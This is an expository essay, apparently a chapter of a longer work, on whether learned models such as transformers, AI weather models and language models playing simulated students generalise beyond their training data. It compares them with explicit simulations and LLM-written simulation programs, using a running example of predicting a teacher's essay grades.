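Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The network did poorly, although the task should have been easy if it already relied on something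 like forces.

The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems, to see what law those answers implied. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One ignored distance and made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times.

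Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the board it produced frequently matched those on the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the problem was partly due to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which intervals were next to each other. It never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the positions during training to make the network more robust to its own errors.

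They then varied how many positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity in its activations. The table shows how well the probes recovered each kind (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Positions visible | Forces, as in Newton's law | Shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same type of network can therefore learn either approach. The version given 100 positions, which fits ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose it.

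The two methods would give different predictions if something knocked a planet off course. An ellipse fitted to all the earlier positions would be wrong, but a force calculated from the latest positions would still be right. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based version to work better in unfamiliar cases, though they call this speculation. It would still fail if the star were heavier, because all the planets in their data orbited a star of the same mass. The network couldn't detect the change from two positions, so it would keep applying the old force.

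A model that extends the pattern of Mr. Pruitt's past marks is like the network that fits ellipses. It may predict his marks very well until his school tells teachers to stop taking off points for weak evidence.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between learned models and explicit simulations, because both forecast the same storms. The simulations divide the atmosphere into a grid and apply the equations of physics to it. The learned models are trained on decades of past weather to predict the next 6 or 12 hours, and they use each prediction as the starting point for the next. They are much faster than the simulations and, on average, often more accurate.

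Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how such a model forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, then had it forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category. It predicted ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, and the storms' paths about as well, but it greatly underestimated the storms' strength.

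The lower the pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. During Hurricane Lee in 2023, the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the restricted version stayed above 980, which is closer to Category 3. When the researchers started forecasts from storms already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted they would weaken. Nothing in its output indicated a problem. Another version, trained with the same amount of data removed at random but with the strong storms left in, forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well.

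Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared learned models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The learned models were mostly better on average, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a ceiling near the old record that the equations of physics don't impose.

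Rare cyclone paths can also be hard for learned models to predict. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Other results are more favourable to learned models. When Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from FourCastNet's training data, the model could still forecast some of the strong storms there. In a later paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), they call this learning from similar events in other places "translocation", and contrast it with extrapolation from weaker events in the same place.

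The researchers' main example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33. Five days ahead, two of three learned models predicted more than 50 millimetres, and the third predicted less than 33. The training data included similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain. The researchers found signs that the models had learned from these storms, but no evidence of extrapolation.

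The most impressive results for a learned model come from Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. They trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its five-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 misplaced their centres by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system. It also predicted wind speeds better than a specialised physics-based model. Alet and colleagues argue that the results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events.

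It does challenge that view for extremes that have precedents, but adding thousands of cyclones to the training data doesn't test what the model would do with a storm stronger than all of them. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) also found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that skill at one part of the task doesn't guarantee skill at another. A related DeepMind model predicted location better than the European centre's physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated their strongest winds.

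Having the right equations doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Alet and colleagues explain that global physics-based models are poor at predicting a cyclone's strength because their grids are too coarse to capture what happens near its centre.

### People in games that nobody has played

We have no equations for people that are as reliable as those for the air, so explicit rules have less of an advantage. Manning and Horton tested this with new games. They started from a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

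Manning and Horton wrote prompts for GPT-4o that described players who think different numbers of steps ahead. They chose the mixture of prompts that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people in the original game. Months later, they created 883,320 new games by varying the rules, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. The table shows how much more probability their mixture gave, in the average game, to people's actual choices than three other predictors did.

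| Compared with | Probability of the actual choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the prompts | 1.54 times as high |
| An explicit model of players who think a limited number of steps ahead | 1.48 times as high |
| Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own choice | 1.38 times as high |

The last two predictors are explicit rules. A computer can work out what they imply for any of the new games, but people often don't follow them. GPT-4o made better predictions using a rough theory of how people reason and whatever else it had learned about them. The theory seems to have been important, since prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched people in one version of the original game but failed in others.

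The new games were all variations on one design. The researchers sampled them at random, so the result should hold for the whole collection, but we can't assume it holds for an auction or a salary negotiation.

The description of Mr. Pruitt contains both kinds of information. "He seldom gives an A" is like the instruction to offer between $6 and $9, and it becomes useless if his school switches to pass/fail grading. "He wants evidence for every claim" would still help predict how he marks a speech or a history project.

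### A new teacher at a familiar school

Ms. Lindqvist has just joined Mr. Pruitt's department, and nobody there has seen her mark anything. The prompt contains several hundred essays with her colleagues' grades, and the model has to predict what grade she will give the essay on school hours.

We can only assume that Ms. Lindqvist grades like her colleagues. A language model should produce a spread of grades like the department's. The toy grader has no setting for her, but its user can try the severities of Mr. Pruitt and his two colleagues. Severities of 5, 1 and 0 give marks of 74, 78 and 79, all Cs. Ms. Ortega would probably also start from how the other teachers grade, and she could ask Ms. Lindqvist where she taught before.

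All three predictions will be wrong if Ms. Lindqvist is unusual, for instance if she cares about style and little about evidence. The toy grader is the most misleading because its teachers differ only in severity, so its three Cs make the grade look more certain than it is. The language model can allow for other differences, but only if it has learned how much teachers vary and doesn't put nearly all its probability on one grade.

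A few marks from her would help a lot, and the school's records show how much weight to give them. Say that severity varies between the school's teachers with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that a teacher's individual marks vary around their own standard with a standard deviation of 8. After n marks, the best estimate of how far her standard is from the average is

average difference so far × n ÷ (n + 4)

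If the teacher's first four marks are on average 8 points below what her colleagues would give, the best estimate is that she marks 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 points lower than they do. If the average difference is still 8 after 16 marks, the estimate rises to 6.4. This resembles translocation in the weather models, because we use what we know about other teachers to make up for limited information about her.

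### A strange marking rule

Now the prompt gives Mr. Pruitt a new rule to follow. Each sentence with an even number of words earns 20 points, and all other sentences earn nothing. Probably no teacher has ever graded like this, but the mark can still be worked out. The essay's five sentences have 5, 13, 8, 14 and 8 words, so three earn points and the mark is 60, the lowest D.

A language model should be able to work this out if it writes down the counts first. A researcher who instead reads the probabilities right after "Grade:" may get a worse answer, because the model would have to count everything in a single pass, and its training data contains far more grades that depend on quality than on even numbers. The toy grader would still give 74 until someone rewrote its code, but after that it would never miscount. A person would usually get it right.

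Models have seen plenty of counting and adding, so only this rule's combination of them is new. Learned simulators of the physical world can also handle some new combinations. *PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, which generates video of what happens after an action, can simulate combinations of conditions absent from its training data. The model is less reliable over several steps, and carried out 75.1% of individual steps correctly but only 34.0% of complete plans.

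Language models can now work out things far harder than a mark of 60. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is computationally very hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Given this proof, it is no longer reasonable to claim that AI models only repeat or rearrange what they have read.

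But a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, whatever anyone does. Mr. Pruitt's grade follows from the new rule only if he obeys it. He might refuse, or he might quietly add points for a student who he thinks deserves better. If there is a 70% chance that he obeys, and he otherwise grades according to the probabilities in the first section, the probability of a D is

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.736

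A model that is better at reasoning can be surer that the rule gives a D, but it can't get the 70% from the rule. It needs evidence about how the teacher, or teachers like him, respond to instructions they find absurd.

Language models have one advantage over the toy grader here. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that models based on past behaviour can fail when a policy changes, because people adapt to the new policy. Manning and Horton think that language models are less open to this criticism than simulations with fixed rules, since they can use a description of the new policy to predict how people might respond. For example, a language model can describe a teacher's objections to a rule in detail, which the toy grader cannot represent, though the teacher may not actually have those objections.

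### An experiment that nobody has run

Beth Barnes, who doubted that the word "simulator" adds much, also objects that a language model asked for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run may predict what people would have written if they had made the result up. This may be very different from the real result. She adds that a text has no well-defined correct continuation unless that exact text occurred in the training data.

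A prompt might begin "Forty English teachers marked this essay after three nights without sleep. On average, their marks fell by". If nobody has run this experiment, most pages that describe it are probably fiction, jokes or attempts to make a point about overwork. Few people who invented such an experiment would make the marks fall by only two points. A base model might therefore predict a large fall, even if real teachers would hardly change their marks.

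The objection seems weaker for models trained to reason, because this training rewards correct answers rather than merely plausible ones. If the result of an experiment follows from known rules, like the time a ball takes to fall on the Moon, such a model can calculate it.

The answer in the sleepless teachers example can't be calculated, and nobody could have rewarded the model for getting it right. Reasoning can still help the model identify that the user wants a realistic forecast, draw on research about tiredness and give less weight to the more dramatic possibilities. But the forecast still depends on what people have written about tired teachers or similar subjects.

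The evidence is mixed. In Vivalt's study, models forecast the results of new economics experiments better than simple rules did, so their answers about unseen experiments aren't always made up. But many similar experiments had probably already been published.

Vafa and colleagues got worse results when they tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the strength at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although such models are trained on a great deal of text about Newton's law. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention forces, so the models had to infer that the law applied. The test was small and current models are much stronger, but the results show that a model can fail to apply a law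 that it could probably state.

We could test Barnes's objection directly. Researchers would ask some people to invent a believable report of the sleepless-teachers experiment, and then actually run it. If the invented reports have marks falling by 12 points on average, the real marks fall by 2, and a model predicts a fall of 5, then its prediction is

(5 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.3

or 30% of the way from the truth to the invention. One experiment could produce such a figure by chance, so researchers would need many of them. They could then compare a base model with a version trained to reason and see whether the training brings the predictions closer to the real results.

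### A school system without records

The hardest case is a school system about which no documents survive. On a hypothetical isolated island, teachers marked essays with one of five coloured stamps, and nobody remembers what the colours meant. The model would have to predict which stamp a teacher there would have put on our essay.

A language model can still give an answer. It might choose green for a decent essay and red for a bad one, because elsewhere green often means good and red often means bad. The toy grader would give the essay 74, but nothing connects 74 to a colour. A historian might look at how similar societies ran their schools, in the hope that the island's schools worked the same way.

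FourCastNet's restricted training data still contained many storms from outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of the missing cyclones. These storms didn't help it forecast strong tropical cyclones, and Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. Similarly, grades from other schools can help the historian predict the island's grades only if teachers at those schools graded for reasons similar to those of the island's teachers.

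With no evidence about which of the five colours is right, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.20. Its penalty under the measure used in training is 1.61, whichever colour is right. A predictor that puts 0.90 on green and 0.025 on each of the others has an average penalty of 2.97 if all five colours are equally likely.

A chat assistant might reply that nobody can know, as a sensible person would. But a researcher who reads off the probabilities after "Stamp:" still gets five numbers, and they may favour one colour as strongly as the numbers for Mr. Pruitt favoured one grade. The researcher can check them by replacing the colours with five made-up words. If the probabilities then become roughly equal, the model gave green a higher probability because of what the colour means to us, rather than anything it had learned about the island.

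## Combining language models with explicit simulations

Some researchers try to combine a language model's ability to offer a guess about almost any situation with an explicit simulation's rules, which anyone can read. Used alone, a language model makes guesses by rules that nobody can look up, and an explicit simulation can't deal with anything its makers left out. The researchers either have language models play the individuals inside a simulation or have a language model write the simulation as a program.

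### A class of simulated students

Test makers usually measure how hard new questions are by trying them on real students, which can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the results. It used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a national American assessment, which publishes the share of fourth-, eighth- or twelfth-grade students who answered each question correctly.

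They first asked ten open models directly what percentage of students would get each question right. The answers had almost no connection with the real percentages. They then had the same models play a class of students, in four steps:

1. They set up a class of 300, with 75 students at the level the assessment calls "below basic", 105 at "basic", 75 at "proficient" and 45 at "advanced". These proportions roughly follow the national results.
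2. For each student and question, they told the model to answer as a student of that grade and level and to forget that it was an AI.
3. They marked each answer right or wrong and calculated the share of the class that got the question right.
4. They fitted a standard formula from educational testing to the answers, to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each group.

The formula is

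probability of a correct answer = e^(ability − difficulty) ÷ (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the student's ability is 1 point higher and 27% if it is 1 point lower. Fitting the formula means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the simulated answers most probable.

The table shows the correlations between the predicted and real shares of correct answers.

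| Method | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 27B, asked directly | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B, playing 300 students | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, playing 300 students | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Three Gemma models combined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The result in the last row is slightly inflated, because the researchers combined the models that had done best on these same questions. Combining all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74. The method worked less well on 150 questions from a British collection, where a Gemma model playing students reached a correlation of 0.31. This was still a little better than a model trained specifically to predict difficulty.

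These results are the reverse of those from the opinion surveys, where post-trained models were better at stating how a group would answer than at answering as its members. One possible reason is that people often write about what share of the public holds an opinion, but rarely about how many students miss a particular maths question. A model that plays a student has to attempt the question, and its mistakes may show how hard the question is even if the model couldn't estimate this when asked. But the model might make the same mistakes without playing a student. Having it answer each question 300 times without a role would show how much the student roles add.

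The researchers explicitly chose the mix of abilities in this simulation, so they could double the number of weak students and run it again. But how a "basic" student arrives at an answer is still hidden in the network. The students also never interact, so this is simpler than a full agent-based simulation.

### Playing a weak student too well

The simulated classes were much worse at predicting which wrong answers students would choose. The most popular wrong answer in the simulated class was also the most popular among real students on only 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. Picking a wrong answer at random would match the real students' most popular one 25% to 33% of the time, since each question has three or four wrong answers.

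For example, in one published answer, Llama 3.1 8B played a student at the lowest level and had to choose the expression that does not equal 2 × 5 × 8. It miscalculated the product as 40 and reasoned that "two times forty" must be the odd one out. It then marked "ten times sixteen", which is correct, so the simulated student's mistake appeared in the explanation but did not affect the answer.

A capable model can't "unknow" what a weak student never learned, so its mistakes tend to be an expert's answers with errors added. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They propose that designers state what the simulated student knows, which misconceptions the student has, and how these change with teaching. For example, a simulated student who believes that a decimal with more digits is always larger should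 say that 0.45 is larger than 0.6 and that 0.123 is larger than 0.2, but should still correctly say that 0.75 is larger than 0.5. The proposal is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it.

Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models with weaker maths make better simulated students, but this doesn't hold for every model. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions itself and had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% and had correlations of 0.46 to 0.56. However, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% and was the worst at simulating students, and Qwen3 4B solved 93% and did better than both Llama models.

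The same difficulty would arise if Mr. Pruitt were tired. A model playing him would have to leave out an objection it could easily make, and the words "he is tired" don't specify which one.

Training a model on people's real records can help it simulate them. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. They first trained a model for each subject on the records of many people, then trained a separate copy on each individual's own records. In chess, these copies matched the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the same players, and 45% for Maia2, a program that predicts the moves of human players at a given skill level. Much of the advantage over GPT-5.4 may therefore come from learning how people at that level play rather than how the individual plays.

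Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulated player found the right move after a tutor explained the mistake. Their simulators did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But this score measures whether the simulated player's move was correct, not whether it matched what the real player did after such an explanation. A simulated student who understood every explanation at once would get a perfect score, even though few real students learn that way.

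A simulator of Mr. Pruitt could use the same two stages, with essays marked by many teachers first and his own marked essays afterwards.

### Crude rules or hidden ones

Researchers turned to language models partly because they were dissatisfied with hand-written rules. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual complaints. Simulations of how opinions spread often reduce a person's whole view of a subject to one number. The modeller has to think of every relevant behaviour, and a small mistake in a rule can change the overall result. A language model can act on instructions in ordinary language and may produce behaviour that nobody wrote into the rules.

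Even critics of the new simulations accept much of this. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) write in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that modellers often assumed whatever rules seemed sensible to them. Other researchers could almost never replicate the results, and some results turned out to come from software bugs. Schelling's model of segregation also drew criticism for leaving out structural racism and discriminatory lending, which makes segregation seem to arise from people's preferences alone.

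The meeting between Mr. Pruitt and his two colleagues had a similar weakness, because each teacher moved halfway towards the group's average severity whatever anyone said. If language models played the three teachers, Mr. Pruitt could defend his standards, win over a colleague or refuse to change.

In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) consider what happens when a modeller makes such a replacement. They start from a well-known model of how people take up a new product, which uses a rule that fits on one line. At each step, often a year, a person adopts the product either because of advertising, with a fixed probability, or because of other people, with a probability that rises with the share of their contacts who already have it.

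If language models play these people, one short conversation has to represent a year of contact. Left alone, the characters may chat about the weather, so the modeller tells them to discuss the product. They may still never reach a decision, so the modeller is tempted to tell them to count how many friends have bought it and compare the price with a limit. The prompt then contains the original rule, and the conversations no longer matter. The teachers' meeting would have the same problem. If the prompt tells Mr. Pruitt to move halfway towards the average, his arguments don't affect the result. Without that instruction, we can't tell which part of the conversation changed his mind.

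Ju and colleagues tested whether language models follow such instructions reliably. They used a simple rule in which each person moves to the average opinion of the contacts who already roughly agree with them. A model had to turn each person's numerical opinion into a short post, read the contacts' posts, write an updated opinion and turn it back into a number. Some prompts produced results close to the rule, but small changes in wording, and even extra spaces, changed how the simulation developed.

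Departing from the rule isn't necessarily a fault, since real people may not follow it either. The effect of the spaces is harder to justify, because nobody's opinion depends on them. Acquaye and colleagues found another unexplained effect when they simulated a class of 50 fourth-graders. Giving the students varied first names raised the correlation with real results from 0.62 to 0.72, but the researchers can't rule out that the names triggered stereotypes.

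Few studies have looked for problems like these. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in which language models play interacting people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and some had another language model judge this. Most reported a single run, although random sampling could make another run turn out differently. None included a proper sensitivity analysis, in which researchers change the assumptions one by one to see how much the results depend on them. When researchers compared the simulations with real data, they often found clear differences. In one simulation of Reddit, an early like or dislike influenced the simulated users more than it influences real ones.

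Better testing could answer many of these criticisms. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, accept simulations with language models as a way to explore ideas if the same pattern appears with different random draws, reworded prompts and different models, and if evidence could show the pattern to be wrong. The simulated teachers' meeting could pass these checks. If the gap between the harshest and the mildest teacher shrinks in nearly every version, it would be worth checking whether the gap also shrinks in real meetings.

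However, testing the results doesn't reveal the hidden rules. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue that a simulation can reproduce an outcome without showing how the outcome comes about. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers although hardly anyone multiplies that way. They conclude that a model without the right internal causes can't be used to find out what would happen if something were different.

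That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. In research by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the effects of many real experiments well, although nobody had shown that its internal causes were the right ones. Zhao and colleagues allow that checking a model against outcomes may be enough for situations that researchers can test. Their argument is strongest for new situations, and for anyone who wants to know why Mr. Pruitt's grades change as well as by how much.

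### Having the model write a program

A language model can also write the code for a simulation instead of playing a person in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a system called WorldCoder that does this in Python. The finished program runs without the language model, so each run is fast and takes little computing power. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, adds that people can inspect the program, replay it and check it separately from the model that wrote it.

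To try this on the essay about school hours, we would give the model the essay and the description of Mr. Pruitt and ask for a program instead of a grade. The numbers here are invented.

- Name the variables: whether Mr. Pruitt is tired, which of the essay's four faults he notices, and the mark.
- Write the rules: he is tired on half of all evenings. He notices each fault with probability 0.8 when he is fresh and 0.5 when he is tired. The mark is 95 minus 7 points for each fault he notices.
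- Run many cases: in each run, the computer draws at random whether he is tired and which faults he notices, then calculates the mark.
- Inspect the results, change an assumption and run the program again.

Over 10,000 runs, the grades should come out roughly like this:

| Grade | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 3% | 40% | 33% | 24% | 0% |

Anyone who reads the program's rules can see why it never gives an F. Even if Mr. Pruitt notices all four faults, the mark is 95 − 28 = 67. If he has ever failed an essay like this one, the program must be wrong, and we can look for the mistake in those rules.

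The program can also estimate whether a source would improve the student's grade. If she cites a relevant study instead of the nap in chemistry, the essay has one less fault, and the chance of a B or better rises from 43% to 68%. Everything else in the program stays the same unless a rule connects it to the source, whereas rewording a prompt can also change other things.

Evidence can change the result too. Suppose we learn that Mr. Pruitt missed an obvious fault in the previous essay, and that the same rules applied to it. We add that essay to the program and throw away every run in which he notices its fault, a method called rejection sampling. About 3,500 of the 10,000 runs remain, and he is tired in 2,500 of them. The probability that he is tired rises from 0.50 to 0.71, and the chance that our student gets a B or better, with the nap still in her essay, rises from 43% to 54%.

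### Programs for unfamiliar problems

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of programming. They wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. A typical story lists who beat whom, and the questions are about how strong an athlete is, how hard she tried in one match and who will win the next.

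Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the programs in stages. It translated the evidence and the questions into code, then added background knowledge, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster. It listed which quantities depend on which others and turned all of this into a program. At most stages it produced several versions, and the system kept the one that Llama scored highest. The computer then answered the questions by rejection sampling.

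The researchers compared the programs' answers with those of human participants. They also had the same Llama model answer the questions itself, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. In all three experiments, the programs matched the human answers better than the model did, whether or not it reasoned first. One experiment included details that other volunteers had made up, such as injuries and performance-enhancing drugs, so nobody could have prepared a program for them in advance. The spread of the programs' answers resembled the spread of the human answers about as closely as one half of the participants resembled the other half.

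The programs may not account for all of the improvement. When Llama wrote them, its prompts included worked examples from other problems, while the prompts for direct answers contained only the story and the instructions that people received. Llama 3.1 is also an old model, and a newer one might gain less from writing a program.

The study measured agreement with people rather than accuracy, because the races never took place. This would be a serious limitation for a weather forecast, but it matters less for an essay grade, which is a human judgement. However, Wong and colleagues predicted the answers of whole groups about everyday matters like strength and effort, and one teacher's standards are harder to guess.

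### Programs that play games

Games are an easier test because their rules are known. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a written description of a game and records of a few games played with random moves. The model wrote a program that represents the state of the game and defines the legal moves, the effect of each move and when the game ends.

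The researchers then turned every recorded move into a test. If the program predicted the wrong result or crashed, they sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction. They repeated this until the program passed every test or the budget ran out. In real games, a search program chose each move by trying out many continuations in the finished simulation.

This combination matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. Gemini chose its moves directly, without a program to search through, so the result shows the value of simulation and search together, not of simulation alone. The search still depends on a good simulation, because exploring moves that the rules forbid is of little use.

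Some of the games involve hidden cards. In the most difficult version, the program's author never learns what those cards were, even after the game. The tests can then check only whether the program's guesses about the cards would produce what the player saw. Mr. Pruitt's tiredness is hidden in the same way, so a program that models it incorrectly could pass every test if its errors cancelled out in the predicted marks.

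A program that passes every test may still be wrong in cases the tests didn't cover. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) also found that a program with a search beats direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. But it reports that predicting every move correctly in randomly played games doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough to play with. A rule that seldom matters in random games may decide a serious one. Similarly, if none of Mr. Pruitt's recorded essays was plagiarised, a program could reproduce all his marks and still give a copied essay a B.

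### Exact answers from wrong assumptions

A model that writes a program for a game can work from a rulebook. There is no rulebook for Mr. Pruitt's grading, so the model has to base the 7 points for each fault on what it has learned about teachers in general, as it would for a direct guess. The table shows the chance of a B or better for different values of this number, with all the other rules unchanged.

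| Points off for each fault | Original essay | Nap replaced by a source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 76% | 100% | 24 |
| 7 | 43% | 68% | 25 |
| 9 | 17% | 30% | 13 |

The student's chances depend almost entirely on a number that the model made up. The advice changes too, because adding a source doesn't help her if Mr. Pruitt takes off only 3 points for a fault. This is a small sensitivity analysis of the sort that Larooij and Törnberg found missing. It takes a few seconds with a program and shows what we most need to find out about Mr. Pruitt. If a language model simply answered "probably a C", its answer might depend on a similar assumption, but we would have no number to change to test it.

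More runs don't make the assumption any more accurate. With 10,000 runs, random variation will usually move the 43% by less than one percentage point. The computer has then worked out the consequences of the rules precisely, but this isn't evidence that Mr. Pruitt follows them. A neat table of percentages can still make the rules look more credible than they are. Taillandier and colleagues warn of a similar effect, "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment gives undue credibility to an untested account of human behaviour.

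Once written, the program will produce the same grades every time it starts from the same random numbers. But if we ask the language model to write the program again, the new one may use different variables or take off 5 points instead of 7. Wong and colleagues made use of this variation by having the model write a separate program for each simulated participant. Ten programs for Mr. Pruitt would likewise give some idea of how uncertain the model is about him, which a single program can't show, although all ten could share the same mistake.

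The program doesn't read the essay either. The count of four faults has to be supplied to it, usually by the language model. If the model misses a fault, or counts something as a fault that Mr. Pruitt wouldn't mind, all 10,000 runs repeat the error.

We can use real marks to correct some of these problems. *G-Sim* (2025) calibrates simulations generated by language models, which means adjusting a simulation's numbers until its results fit the data. In the experiment with 20 teachers, we could use Mr. Pruitt's 40 marked essays to estimate how many points he takes off for a fault, then compare the program's predictions for the other 60 with those of the language model that wrote it.

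Calibration works only if the program has the right variables. Suppose Mr. Pruitt enjoys personal stories and would have given the essay extra points for the nap in chemistry. The program treats the nap as a fault, so changing the number of points per fault won't fix the prediction. Someone has to notice that the program's predictions are too low for essays with personal stories, and then add a rule.
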